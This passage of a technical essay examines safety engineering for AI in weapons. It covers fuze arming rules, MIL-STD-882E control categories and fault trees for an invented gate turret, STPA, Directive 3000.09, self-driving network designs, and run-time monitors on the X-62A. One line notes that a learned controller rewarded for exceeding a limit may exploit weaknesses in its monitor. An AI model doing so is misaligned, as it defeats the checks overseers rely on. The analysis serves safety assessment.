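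Others object that the launch signal and the disconnection are events inside the system, not physical conditions. Army reviewers also dislike relying on such events, but removing them would not answer the objection to second-hand reports of acceleration. The acceleration itself is a very good sign of launch, since eight seconds at 10 g takes a missile to about 785 m/s, a speed no truck or dockside crane can reach. But the fuze receives only a message about the acceleration, and a faulty processor can send the same message while the missile is on a storage rack.

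Sauerlaender compares two ways of using acceleration to open a lock. A weight can push the lock open directly, or a sensor can turn the acceleration into an electrical signal. That signal then passes through wires, amplifiers and a processor before a motor or small explosive charge moves the lock. Each conversion adds parts that can fail and places where interference can imitate the signal.

Sharing the guidance system's sensors would still save weight and cost, because the missile already carries an accelerometer. Janow's overview says that the Army board's "preference is always to have separate environmental and guidance sensors". If the fuze has to share them, the board wants it to receive their raw data. The data may pass through the guidance computer, provided the computer doesn't modify it and the fuze's own logic interprets it. Fowler describes another compromise, in which the computer's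 message includes a code based on the sensor's readings. The fuze can check this code, which must be one that a malfunctioning computer could not produce by itself.

If the guidance computer interprets the data, it becomes part of the safety system. Fowler writes that it would then have to meet the one-in-a-million limit itself, because the fuze can't distinguish a real launch from signals generated by "an out-of-control computer". He judged this too expensive in most cases, even for the guidance computers of 1999. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) lists requirements for Revision F: the control of safety features must be isolated from the weapon's other processes, arming logic must be used for nothing else, and electronic fuzes must divide control between at least two logic devices.

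A single AI that sensed the launch, guided the weapon and armed the warhead would conflict with each of these requirements. One software fault could produce both "launched" and "at a safe distance", even if the AI drew on separate sensors such as an accelerometer, a pressure gauge and a satellite receiver, so *β* would be close to 100%. In the example above, the joint failure rate would rise from one in a million towards one in 1,000. Engineers would also have to certify the entire AI as fuze equipment and recertify it after retraining, a step that a mechanical sensor such as a weight on a spring does not require.

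These rules still allow AI in the rest of the weapon. Redington explains that, under the Army board's guidance, analysts assume a failure probability of around 100% for software and microprocessors. A design can still pass if something else reliably blocks the effects of a failure. With the shell's two locks, for example, a trigger program that sent a firing signal every time someone switched it on would be harmless until the gun had fired. A designer can therefore use a neural network to steer a missile or time its explosion without proving that the network is safe, as long as it can't open the locks. Keeping the network from opening the locks is much easier than verifying it, and keeps most of the benefits of coupling.

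### Review boards, exceptions and cheap drones

Independent boards check that designers have followed the standard. The Army Fuze Safety Review Board has seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 technical advisers, according to *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026). The Navy and Air Force have similar bodies. The Army board certifies a fuze before initial production and again before troops receive it. Each certificate covers one configuration in one application, because a condition that occurs only at launch in one weapon may be part of normal handling in another. Under the board's flowchart, however, the official in charge of a programme can go ahead without a certificate.

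The board sometimes accepts designs that do not fully meet the standard. Some shells need to burst in the air above an enemy behind a wall, so a fire-control computer sets the bursting point. The board prefers the fuze to sense the launch before it accepts the final command to arm. In one such design, a small piston had to break a metal tab to arm the fuze. Janow acknowledges that this departed from two principles, since the tab blocked the barrier without locking it and the piston used stored energy. The board accepted the design after tests with the other lock missing and a review of how such pistons had failed.

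The two-condition rule is harder to apply to small drones. A quadcopter lifts off gently, so its fuze can't use launch acceleration, and a hovering drone moves much like one a soldier is carrying. Unlike a shell, a drone may also return with its warhead unused. Under a new US guideline on remotely controlled fuzes for drones, users should be able to recover the systems safely. This matters for the Ukrainian-style drone that aborts an attack and has to land with four kilograms of explosives.

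Cost and the demand for speed make this requirement harder to meet. Fowler put the price of a safety and arming device at $500 to $15,000 in 1999, about 1% of the price of a guided missile. Even the cheapest would cost more than one of The Fourth Law's $480 drones. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that a July 2025 Pentagon memo gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. In DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026), Ben Harris, who heads an industry consortium, expects manufacturers to complain that some safety demands slow production. He hopes the two sides will agree on a few safe, quick-to-build designs, and thinks modified versions of existing systems could be ready in 12 months. With standard parts, drone makers would not each have to design their own fuze, but a flaw in a standard part would affect every drone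 that used it.

Safety features also make some weapons fail when they should work. Under Fowler's guide, a device should arm and fire correctly at least 99.5% of the time. If two locks have to open and nothing else can fail, each must open 99.75% of the time. A dud can get the crew killed if the target is about to shoot at them, so designers have to limit the number of locks.

### Accidental arming and the wrong target

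A fuze's safety features prevent the weapon from arming until it has actually been launched and has travelled far enough. They do not check what the weapon is flying towards. When USS Gettysburg fired at a friendly F/A-18 in 2024, the missile had been launched and had flown away from the ship, so even a perfect fuze would have armed. The mistake was in the captain's decision and the data behind it.

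Fowler notes that the standard's safety requirements normally don't apply to the part of a fuze that detects the target. Barth reports that some current fuzes use AI in that part, which the one-in-a-million limit usually doesn't cover.

The two-condition method is hard to extend to target identification because there is no equivalent of launch acceleration. Thousands of g in a gun barrel are easy to measure and almost impossible to encounter by accident, but no single measurement distinguishes a hostile truck from a farmer's. A designer can require two sources, such as a radar and a camera or two neural networks, to give the same identification, though networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes. Engineers can estimate *β* for a pair of locks by examining the housing, wiring and power supply. To estimate it for two classifiers, they would need a large collection of cases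 in which at least one was wrong, including kinds of vehicle and weather absent from both training sets.

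## Assessing a gun turret under US system safety rules

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), covers the safety of a whole US weapon, including the software that picks its targets. Engineers who follow it list what could go wrong, judge how bad each outcome would be and work out how much checking each piece of software needs. The turret below is an invented example with two versions, one unified and one separated.

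### The turret and its hazards

Suppose a remotely operated machine gun turret stands beside the gate of a military base. It has a camera and a neural network that draws boxes around people and labels them hostile or harmless. In turret A, the computer that runs the network also aims the gun and commands fire. In turret B, the same network advises an operator in a bunker, who holds down a switch to consent to a shot. The firing circuit of turret B runs through an interlock, a relay on a separate circuit board that prevents the gun from firing unless the switch is down.

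In the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. Both turrets have at least these four:

| Hazard | Worst likely result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires without anyone's consent | Death | Catastrophic |
| The gun fires at the wrong target | Death | Catastrophic |
| The gun swings round during maintenance | A permanently damaged hand | Critical |
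| The gun does not fire at an attacker | Death, caused by the attacker | Disputable |

"Catastrophic" covers any death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that put three people in hospital. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. One death is enough for the highest severity, so a turret that might kill one farmer gets the same severity as a missile battery that might shoot down an airliner.

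The last hazard is disputable because the standard counts a function as safety-critical only if its failure leads directly to the harm, and here an enemy does the killing. Engineers might treat a gun's failure to fire as poor performance and leave it out of the safety assessment. That would favour turret B, because any safeguard against wrong shots can also block correct ones, and the assessment would not count those failures.

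The standard rates most hazards by combining severity with probability. A hazard that can kill is a high risk if it is likely to occur sometime in the weapon's life, and still a medium risk if its probability is below one in a million. Only removing the hazard lowers the rating further, and training and warnings do not count as removal.

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E said little about civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that Change 1, issued in September 2023, added civilian harm to the standard. The Pentagon plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. A bullet can't be aborted once fired, so the nearest equivalent for the turret is a burst that stops when the operator releases the switch. A working group had also planned to draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F,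 but in May 2026 a safety supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still referred to 882E.

### Five categories of software control

Under the standard, engineers assess a software function by how much control it has rather than by its probability of failure, which they can't estimate from past data as they can for a relay. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (Smith, 2012) gives the order of work. Engineers start from a hazard, put the software in one of five control categories, combine the category with the severity to get a criticality index, then check that the developer has done the work required at that index.

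| Category | Definition, in short | Index if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and intervene | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent harm | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or generates information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards against each hazardous condition | 2 |
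| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid harm | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4, which applies to less severe harm, requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires none of this work. If the developer skips any index 1 work, the programme manager must either pay for it or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

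JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the armed services' software safety authorities, has engineers assign an index to each software function, not to the weapon as a whole. It also warns that the safety programme will probably fall short if the contract doesn't specify the developer's tasks.

In turret A, the function that commands fire is in category 1. The network is also in category 1, although it moves nothing itself, because its label leads to a shot with no check in between. A function that only records video for training new operators could be in category 5.

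A supplier might claim category 2 for turret A by giving a supervisor an emergency stop button. That would put the supervisor on the loop, but category 2 requires enough time to intervene. If the gun fires ten rounds a second and the supervisor takes two seconds to react, it will fire 20 rounds before it stops.

### When turret B earns a lower category

Turret B's firing function meets part of category 3's requirements, because a person must complete the command. But category 3 also requires redundant safeguards, and a single relay has no backup, so a cautious assessor would choose category 2. Where a death is possible, category 2 has the same index as category 1, so turret B's firing software would need the same amount of analysis and testing as turret A's.

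Suppose the designers add a second barrier, a separately wired key switch that cuts power to the gun's firing mechanism. The firing software could then reasonably be placed in category 3, in which case the index becomes 2.

The claim fails if the barriers are not independent of the software. For example, to save cable, a designer might route the signal from the operator's consent switch through the main computer on its way to the relay. The relay would still be on a separate board, but a faulty computer could now send it a false consent signal. If the key switch's signal takes the same route, neither barrier can stop that computer, and the firing software is back in category 1. A brochure might not show the difference between the two versions of turret B, so an assessor would have to trace the wiring.

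The network that labels people is harder to move out of category 2. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm, so it does not fit advice on whom to shoot, although a supplier might argue that it does because the gun does not fire if the operator ignores the advice. Such advice belongs in category 3 at best, and only if several independent safeguards cover both the detection and the display of targets. An operator who sees only the network's labelled video has no such safeguards. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, takes "several" to mean at least three. An optical sight, radio beacons on friendly troops and a guard with a telephone might qualify, if no single fault could defeat them all.

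Even if the network did reach index 2, the saving would be small. Code analysis can find mistakes in the program that loads the camera image and runs the network. It reveals little about whom the network will classify as hostile, because that depends on numbers learned in training. The in-depth safety tests matter most for the network, and they are compulsory at both levels. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and shows how military engineers could use a car industry standard alongside it.

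### A small fault tree

The control category determines how much work the developer must do, while a fault tree estimates how well the barriers protect people. Analysts start with an unwanted event and trace it back to the failures that could cause it. If the event requires several independent failures, they multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one failure is enough, the event is at least as likely as the most likely failure.

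The difficulty is again the software. A Pentagon handbook, which Smith quotes, tells analysts to give software errors a probability of one "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". The tree then assumes the software always fails, so only the other barriers can lower the estimated risk.

Assume that the relay fails to block a shot once in 1,000 times, and that an operator faced with a wrong target approves it one time in ten. For turret B, with one relay wired directly to the consent switch, the two deadly hazards have these trees:

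- *Firing without consent* = software commands fire (1) AND relay fails (0.001) = 0.001
- *Firing at the wrong target* = software calls a harmless person hostile (1) AND [operator approves (0.1) OR relay fails (0.001)] = 1 − (0.9 × 0.999) = 0.101

The relay makes firing without consent 1,000 times less likely than in turret A, but it does little to prevent shots at the wrong target, because it lets through any shot the operator approves. Making the relay ten times more reliable would only lower the wrong-target figure from 10.09% to 10.01%.

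The operator's one-in-ten error rate depends on having a source of information independent of the network, such as an optical sight. An operator who has only the network's label will often repeat its mistakes, much as the participants in Holbrook's experiments deferred to the robot. A cautious assessment would give such an operator no credit for catching the network's errors.

| Design | Fires without consent | Fires at the wrong target |
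|---|---|---|
| Turret A | 1 | 1 |
| Turret B, operator sees only the labelled video | 0.001 | 1 |
| Turret B, operator also has an optical sight | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| The same, plus an independent key switch that fails once in 1,000 times | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Turret B with a sight, but the relay's signal passes through the main computer | 1 | 1 |

These are the chances of harm once the software has made a mistake. If it mislabels one harmless person in 1,000, and 50 harmless people pass the gate each day, Turret A would fire at about 18 of them a year and Turret B with an optical sight at about two. That is a large improvement, but still far too many for a gun at a gate.

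The result depends heavily on the operator's error rate. Smith uses one in 1,000, which would cut turret B's wrong-target figure from 10% to 0.2%. Sauerlaender, who wrote about fuze design, thought even one in 100 very optimistic. An assessor would need to test real operators with deliberately wrong labels before accepting any of these numbers.

An invented launcher in Smith's talk also shows why the cautious convention is useful. If the probability of software failure is set to one, the chance of an accidental launch is about one in a million. Setting it to 0.1 lowers that chance by a factor of about 270,000. A tenfold improvement can have that effect only if the tree multiplies the probabilities of at least six software failures as if they were independent. If one programming error could cause all of them, the real chance of a launch might fall only tenfold.

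The standard ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design, add engineered safeguards, add warnings and, last, rely on procedures and training. They should avoid relying on these last two alone for hazards that can kill. The relay is an engineered safeguard, so it ranks above the operator's judgment, which depends largely on training. A metal stop that prevents the gun from pointing at the road would also rank above the operator's judgment, and it would work even if the network and the operator were both wrong. If half the harmless people walk along that road, the stop would halve the number of wrong shots.

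### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

Someone can die even when every part of the turret works as designed. Suppose turret B's operator sees a man raise a rifle, checks through the optical sight and holds down the switch. While the gun swings round, the man steps behind a wall. The network's box moves to a woman standing beside him, and the gun fires at her. She was harmless, but the operator had good reason to consent, and the relay closed because the switch was down. A fault tree that covers only broken parts and wrong labels would miss this case if the network mislabelled nobody and only followed the nearest person.

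System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for such cases by treating safety as a control problem. The analyst draws each control loop, in which a controller gives a command, something carries it out, and feedback returns to the controller. The controller has a picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date. In turret B, the operator controls the gun and gets feedback from the video and the sight.

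The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe in four ways. For the operator's consent, the answers might be:

| How consent could be unsafe | Example | Possible design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The operator waits for a clearer picture while an attacker opens fire | Alert the operator at first detection |
| Given when it should not be | The operator thinks a friendly patrol has returned, but it is still outside | Show the patrol's status beside the video |
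| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The box moves to someone else after the operator consents | Tie consent to one target and cancel it if the box jumps |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator keeps the switch down and the gun moves on to a second person | End consent after each burst |

These questions would also have been worth asking about the Patriot batteries of 2003, where the firing mode determined whether the order to get ready was harmless or fatal.

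The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) recognised part of this problem. It warned that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that was no longer hostile, when a person could have noticed the change. However, the guide offers general principles and leaves the solutions to designers. It also assigns control to an "authorized entity", which can be a person or a machine, to allow for expected future systems with no human controller. Turret A's own computer could therefore be the authorized entity.

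A skilled analyst could add the moving box to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, and the four questions make that more likely. STPA does not estimate probabilities, though, and a manager can't tell from a list of 100 unsafe scenarios which ones to pay to fix. It makes sense to find the scenarios with STPA and then use a fault tree to check how many independent barriers protect against each one.

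### What Directive 3000.09 reviews

Safety engineers could complete all this work without any senior official deciding whether the Pentagon should build the turret. That decision comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version listed human error, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of such failures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 edition grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found that the update clarified the policy more than it changed it.

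The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that there are plans for realistic tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

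The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships also covers those that defend occupied bases and vehicles, again only if the targets are equipment, not people. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

| Turret | Class under the directive | Senior review? | Control category of the network |
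|---|---|---|---|
| A, firing at people | Autonomous | Yes | 1 |
| A, with a supervisor, firing at drones that attack an occupied base | Supervised autonomous | No | 1, or 2 if there is time to intervene |
| B, operator sees only the labelled video | Semi-autonomous | No | 2 |
| B, with several independent sources | Semi-autonomous | No | 3 |

The directive uses "semi-autonomous" to mean that a person selects the targets, while MIL-STD-882E uses it for software that other safeguards can still stop or whose output an operator must act on immediately.

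The directive classifies weapons by function more than architecture. CSIS calls its definition "functional, not physical". If a contractor split turret A's software among four computers that passed their results along automatically, the turret would still be autonomous. If the contractor replaced turret B's relay with a line of code, the turret would still be semi-autonomous as long as the operator chose each target, but it would lose its only protection against a software fault.

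The directive addresses architecture indirectly, by referring designers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. It also requires that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets by itself when its radio link fails. But it does not require the interlock, or specify what an operator must be able to see apart from the software's output. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews are.

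The White House order of June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Under the order, AI systems should be controllable, which is defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor with a stop button might satisfy this definition even for turret A, so an update that followed it closely would not have to require a gate.

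### British practice

Britain's main rule on military AI, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it doesn't settle whether turret B's operator needs an optical sight.

The British safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, differs more from the US approach. It requires the supplier to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The supplier of turret B would have to state explicitly that its operators will catch most wrong labels and support that claim, perhaps with trials in which testers deliberately mislabel people. The US criticality index determines what work the turret's software requires, but none of that work has to measure the operator's error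 rate, so American engineers would need to get it from another part of their assessment.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe.

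## Self-driving cars and a test fighter: one network or several modules

The network in the gun turret produces a label, which an operator or a tester can compare with the picture. An end-to-end model can turn the same picture into an action without producing a label. Engineers have most experience of such models in self-driving cars, where the main alternative is a *modular pipeline*, in which separate programs detect the objects around the car, predict how they will move, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes.

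Both designs have long histories. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a research vehicle using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser scan. It had 29 units between its inputs and outputs, and roughly 37,000 connections. Most developers still use modular pipelines and increasingly put neural networks inside the modules, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026). But end-to-end systems are common enough that *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests both designs.

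Driving is easier than choosing targets in some respects. A car must avoid hitting anyone, so it can brake for a pedestrian without identifying them, whereas a weapon has to tell a soldier from a farmer. Other road users rarely try to fool the car. A car company can record millions of ordinary journeys that show what human drivers did, while armed forces have few recordings of real engagements and may never learn whether a target was the right one. A car can usually slow down when its system is uncertain, but a ship's gun that holds fire may let a missile through.

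### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a parked van 20 metres ahead. A child is standing at the van's front corner, about to cross, and the car's camera captures only her head and one shoulder.

In a modular car, the perception module detects the van with a score of 0.98 but gives the half-hidden child a score of 0.35 for "pedestrian". Its designers set the threshold at 0.5, so it reports the van to the later modules but not the child. The prediction module correctly predicts that the van will stay where it is. The planner treats the lane as clear and keeps the speed at 40 km/h. The modules after perception all work properly, but the child is missing from the list of objects they receive.

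If the child steps out and the software recognises her only when she is 10 metres away, the car will hit her at about 20 km/h, assuming it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car has already slowed to 25 km/h near the van, it can stop in under six metres.

Even if the software recognised the child earlier, it would still lose some of what the camera saw. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class, without the surrounding context, so its output would not show that she is looking at a friend across the road. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons end. The perception software marks the road as free space, much as it would on a highway, but a careful driver would slow down because children may step out between the parked vehicles.

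An end-to-end network turns the same image into thousands of internal numbers and then into steering, throttle and braking, with no threshold that removes the shoulder. If the drivers in its training recordings slowed down near vans and school buses, the network may have learned to do the same, even though no part of it is labelled "child". Or it may have learned nothing useful, because half-hidden children are rare in the recordings.

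| Part | What it passes on | What can get lost | What an engineer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Boxes, classes, positions | Faint shapes, where someone is looking | Compare its boxes with images that people have labelled |
| Prediction module | Likely path of each object | Anything without a box | Compare its predictions with what happened |
| Planning module | A path and speed | Reasons for caution missing from its map | Give it an invented map with a child and see if the car slows |
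| End-to-end network | Steering, throttle, braking | Anything training did not teach it to use | Change the picture and see how the driving changes |

Engineers can also probe an end-to-end network's internal numbers for signs that it detected the child. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella acknowledge this possibility in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), but they concentrate on modular systems, partly because a person can see what each component is responsible for.

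### What joint training gains

A modular car could keep the faint detection if its perception module passed on the score of 0.35 and the planner slowed down for possible pedestrians. But an engineer would have to foresee that the planner needed the score. End-to-end training can find useful information without anyone specifying it in advance. NVIDIA's engineers made a related case for PilotNet, their network for steering from a single camera. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023), the engineers argued that training all the internal parts to improve overall driving works better than optimising one module at a time.

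Training measures an error and changes each internal number slightly in the direction that reduces it. If engineers train a detector separately, the error usually counts wrong or missing boxes. Missing a person behind a fence may then cost as much as missing the child, although only the child affects how the car should drive. In joint training, the error is in the driving itself. Let *E* be that error, *b* the braking, *s* the pedestrian score and *w* one of the detector's internal numbers. The effect of *w* on the error through that score is

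d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*b* × d*b*/d*s* × d*s*/d*w*

The threshold breaks this chain because raising the score from 0.35 to 0.36 still produces "no pedestrian". The braking doesn't change, so the middle term is zero and the detector learns nothing from the near miss. If the planner receives the score itself, a small increase produces slightly more braking, and training can strengthen whatever in the network responded to the shoulder.

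Joint training could likewise preserve the uncertainty behind a weapon's "hostile" label, but it needs a correct action to compare with the network's own. A car can reasonably copy a driver's recorded braking, but a recorded decision to fire is a poor example if nobody has established that the target was hostile. A network trained on the Patriot engagements of 2003 would learn to copy two fatal mistakes along with the nine successes.

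### Tracing, specifying and retesting

After the modular car hits the child, an investigator can find the score of 0.35 in its log and see that the detection was discarded because it fell below the threshold. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.3, replay the scene and count how many harmless shadows now make the car brake. After the same accident in an end-to-end car, the investigator might learn from the log only that the network output zero braking. The network may have failed to detect the child, or it may have detected her but responded as though she would wait. Engineers could add more recordings of half-hidden children and retrain the network, but retraining might also change how the car behaves at roundabouts.

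Requirements are also harder to write for an end-to-end network. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) splits the rule against running people over into two parts. The car must detect all pedestrians, and it must avoid all those it detects. Engineers can state the second part precisely because the planner receives positions and speeds, but nobody has an exact description of every image that contains a pedestrian, in any weather and from any angle. In a modular car, engineers can at least verify avoidance separately. An end-to-end network gives them no list of detected pedestrians to check against.

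Modules are also easier to retest. Ullrich and colleagues explain that if the interface between two modules is fixed, engineers can update one without rechecking the whole car, provided the new version meets its specification. Without that shortcut, testing can become impossible. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the failure rate required of safety-critical systems at around one in 100 million hours and argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. Confirming such a rate by driving would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. If engineers retrained an end-to-end network after the first year, they could not assume that the old version's hours still counted.

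Modules lose some of this advantage when they depend on one another in both directions. Suppose the prediction module takes the car's plan into account and forecasts that the child will wait if the car keeps going. The planner then keeps going because of that forecast. Each module may meet its own specification, but the reasoning is circular. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking modules separately has limits here, and report that predictions based on the car's own plan tend to produce more aggressive driving. Yet developers have a good reason to connect the two modules, because a car that never allows for other people's reactions may be too cautious to merge into traffic.

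### Evidence from driving tests

Driving data do not settle the choice between one network and several modules. Kapse's review found a lack of comprehensive studies directly comparing the two designs and no standard benchmarks for a fair comparison. Kapse devised 12 yes-or-no criteria for recommending an architecture, covering safety rules, surroundings, data and deployment, and applied them to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023. The recommendations matched the actual designs in seven cases, counting partial matches. The criteria therefore roughly describe what engineers chose, but they give no evidence that those choices made driving safer.

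A fair road comparison would use the same sensors, streets and amount of training data for both designs. Even then, if one design had a serious failure every 100,000 hours and the other every 200,000, each would have to drive nearly five million hours to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers therefore rely heavily on recordings and simulators.

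*DriveE2E* (2025) compares the main kinds of test. In an *open-loop* test, the software processes a recorded journey and proposes actions, but these don't affect the images it receives next. Suppose a network steers 20 cm too far to the right every second. The next image still comes from the human driver's correct position, so the error never grows. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car goes where the software steers it, so the same error puts it a metre off course after five seconds, perhaps on the kerb.

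This matters especially for networks that imitate good drivers, because their training recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Iberraken and Adouane report that Waymo's researchers added artificial disturbances and collisions to the training examples for ChauffeurNet, an experimental network.

In a typical closed-loop test, software also controls the other road users, and they may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* instead has them repeat movements recorded on real roads while the tested car moves freely and receives simulated images. The movements are realistic, but the recorded road users don't react to the tested car. If it brakes for the child, a recorded cyclist behind it may ride into it, although a real cyclist would have stopped. This weakness would be worse in a weapon test, because a recorded enemy can't respond to being attacked.

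### Training together while keeping readable outputs

Some systems combine the two designs. Iberraken and Adouane describe an early example, in which a network reduced each camera image to 13 indicators, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane markings. A conventional controller then used these indicators and the car's speed to drive around tracks in a racing game. An engineer could check each indicator against the true distance or angle, but none of the indicators could represent a child behind a van.

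More recent hybrids, such as the research system UniAD, train perception, prediction and planning together but still produce object tracks and predicted paths that people can read. Training reduces a combined error, for example

*E* = *E*(driving) + *a* × *E*(detection) + *c* × *E*(prediction)

where *a* and *c* set how much the readable outputs matter. If both are zero, training has no reason to keep those outputs accurate. If they are very large, the network again puts effort into boxes that make no difference to the driving.

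A readable output is a useful safeguard only if the planner relies on it. In many hybrids, the planner also receives some of the network's internal numbers to avoid losing information. The display could then show a correct box around the child while the planner responded to something else. Engineers can test for this by deleting the child from the intermediate data and checking whether the car stops braking. In a weapon, they could change "friendly" to "hostile" in the same way and see whether the recommendation to fire changed. If it didn't, an operator would be checking a label that had no influence on the shot.

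Sifakis sees growing interest in modular architectures after the car industry's early use of end-to-end systems. Kapse regards hybrids as a promising compromise but lists proving their safety as an open problem. If engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can still limit what it can do.

### The X-62A and run-time assurance

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. Controllers trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them 1.1 seconds from a collision if that was their closing speed.

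The X-62A's software fired no weapons, and safety pilots on board could switch it off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, too fast for anyone to prove each new version safe from scratch.

*Run-time assurance* reduces the amount that engineers have to prove. They verify a simple monitor and a backup controller thoroughly, and let the complex controller change. Ordinary F-16s already have a system of this kind to protect human pilots, which pulls the aircraft up automatically when it predicts a crash into the ground. With a learned controller, the process works like this:

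1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor calculates what would happen if the aircraft followed that command for a moment and the backup controller then took over.
3. If the aircraft could still recover above the permitted height, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the monitor blocks the command, and the backup controller levels the wings and pulls up.
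5. Once the aircraft is safely clear of the limit, the learned controller can resume.

Suppose the lowest permitted height is 1,500 metres and the jet is diving at 250 m/s, 30 degrees below horizontal. The backup controller may need two seconds to take over and level the wings. It then pulls up with an acceleration of 39 m/s², or about 4 g after allowing for gravity. The height lost is roughly

*v* × sin *θ* × *t* + (*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*)

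where *v* is the speed, *θ* the dive angle, *t* the delay and *a* the acceleration. The first term is the 250 metres lost during the delay, and the second is the 214 metres lost in the pull-up. The monitor therefore has to act by 1,964 metres. In a 60-degree dive the loss would be 1,230 metres, and it would have to act by 2,730 metres. Waiting until the jet actually reached 1,500 metres would be too late in both cases.

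The designers would add a margin for wind and measurement errors. If the margin were too large, the monitor would keep interrupting manoeuvres the jet needed to win the fight. The monitor also needs its own source of height data, because a faulty altimeter shared with the learned controller could cause both to classify a dangerous dive as safe. A controller that benefits from exceeding a limit may also find such weaknesses.

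### Why altitude is easier to monitor than identity

Altitude is a number with an agreed meaning, and the laws of motion predict how it will change. Sifakis calls a constraint that must always hold, like the minimum height, an invariant goal. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, for which researchers formally proved several safety properties. They could do this because the network's inputs were quantities such as the other aircraft's position, not raw images.

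A monitor that checked whether a truck was hostile would itself have to identify the truck. If a simple program could do this reliably, the complex program it monitors would be unnecessary. Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly argue that software able to find every pedestrian in an image without error would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. A second network could act as the monitor, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

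Timing also makes target identification harder to monitor than altitude. A jet approaches its minimum height over several seconds, so a monitor can predict the breach and prevent it. A wrong identification has no such gradual approach to a limit, since the software may call a farmer's truck hostile from the first image and stay equally confident until impact.

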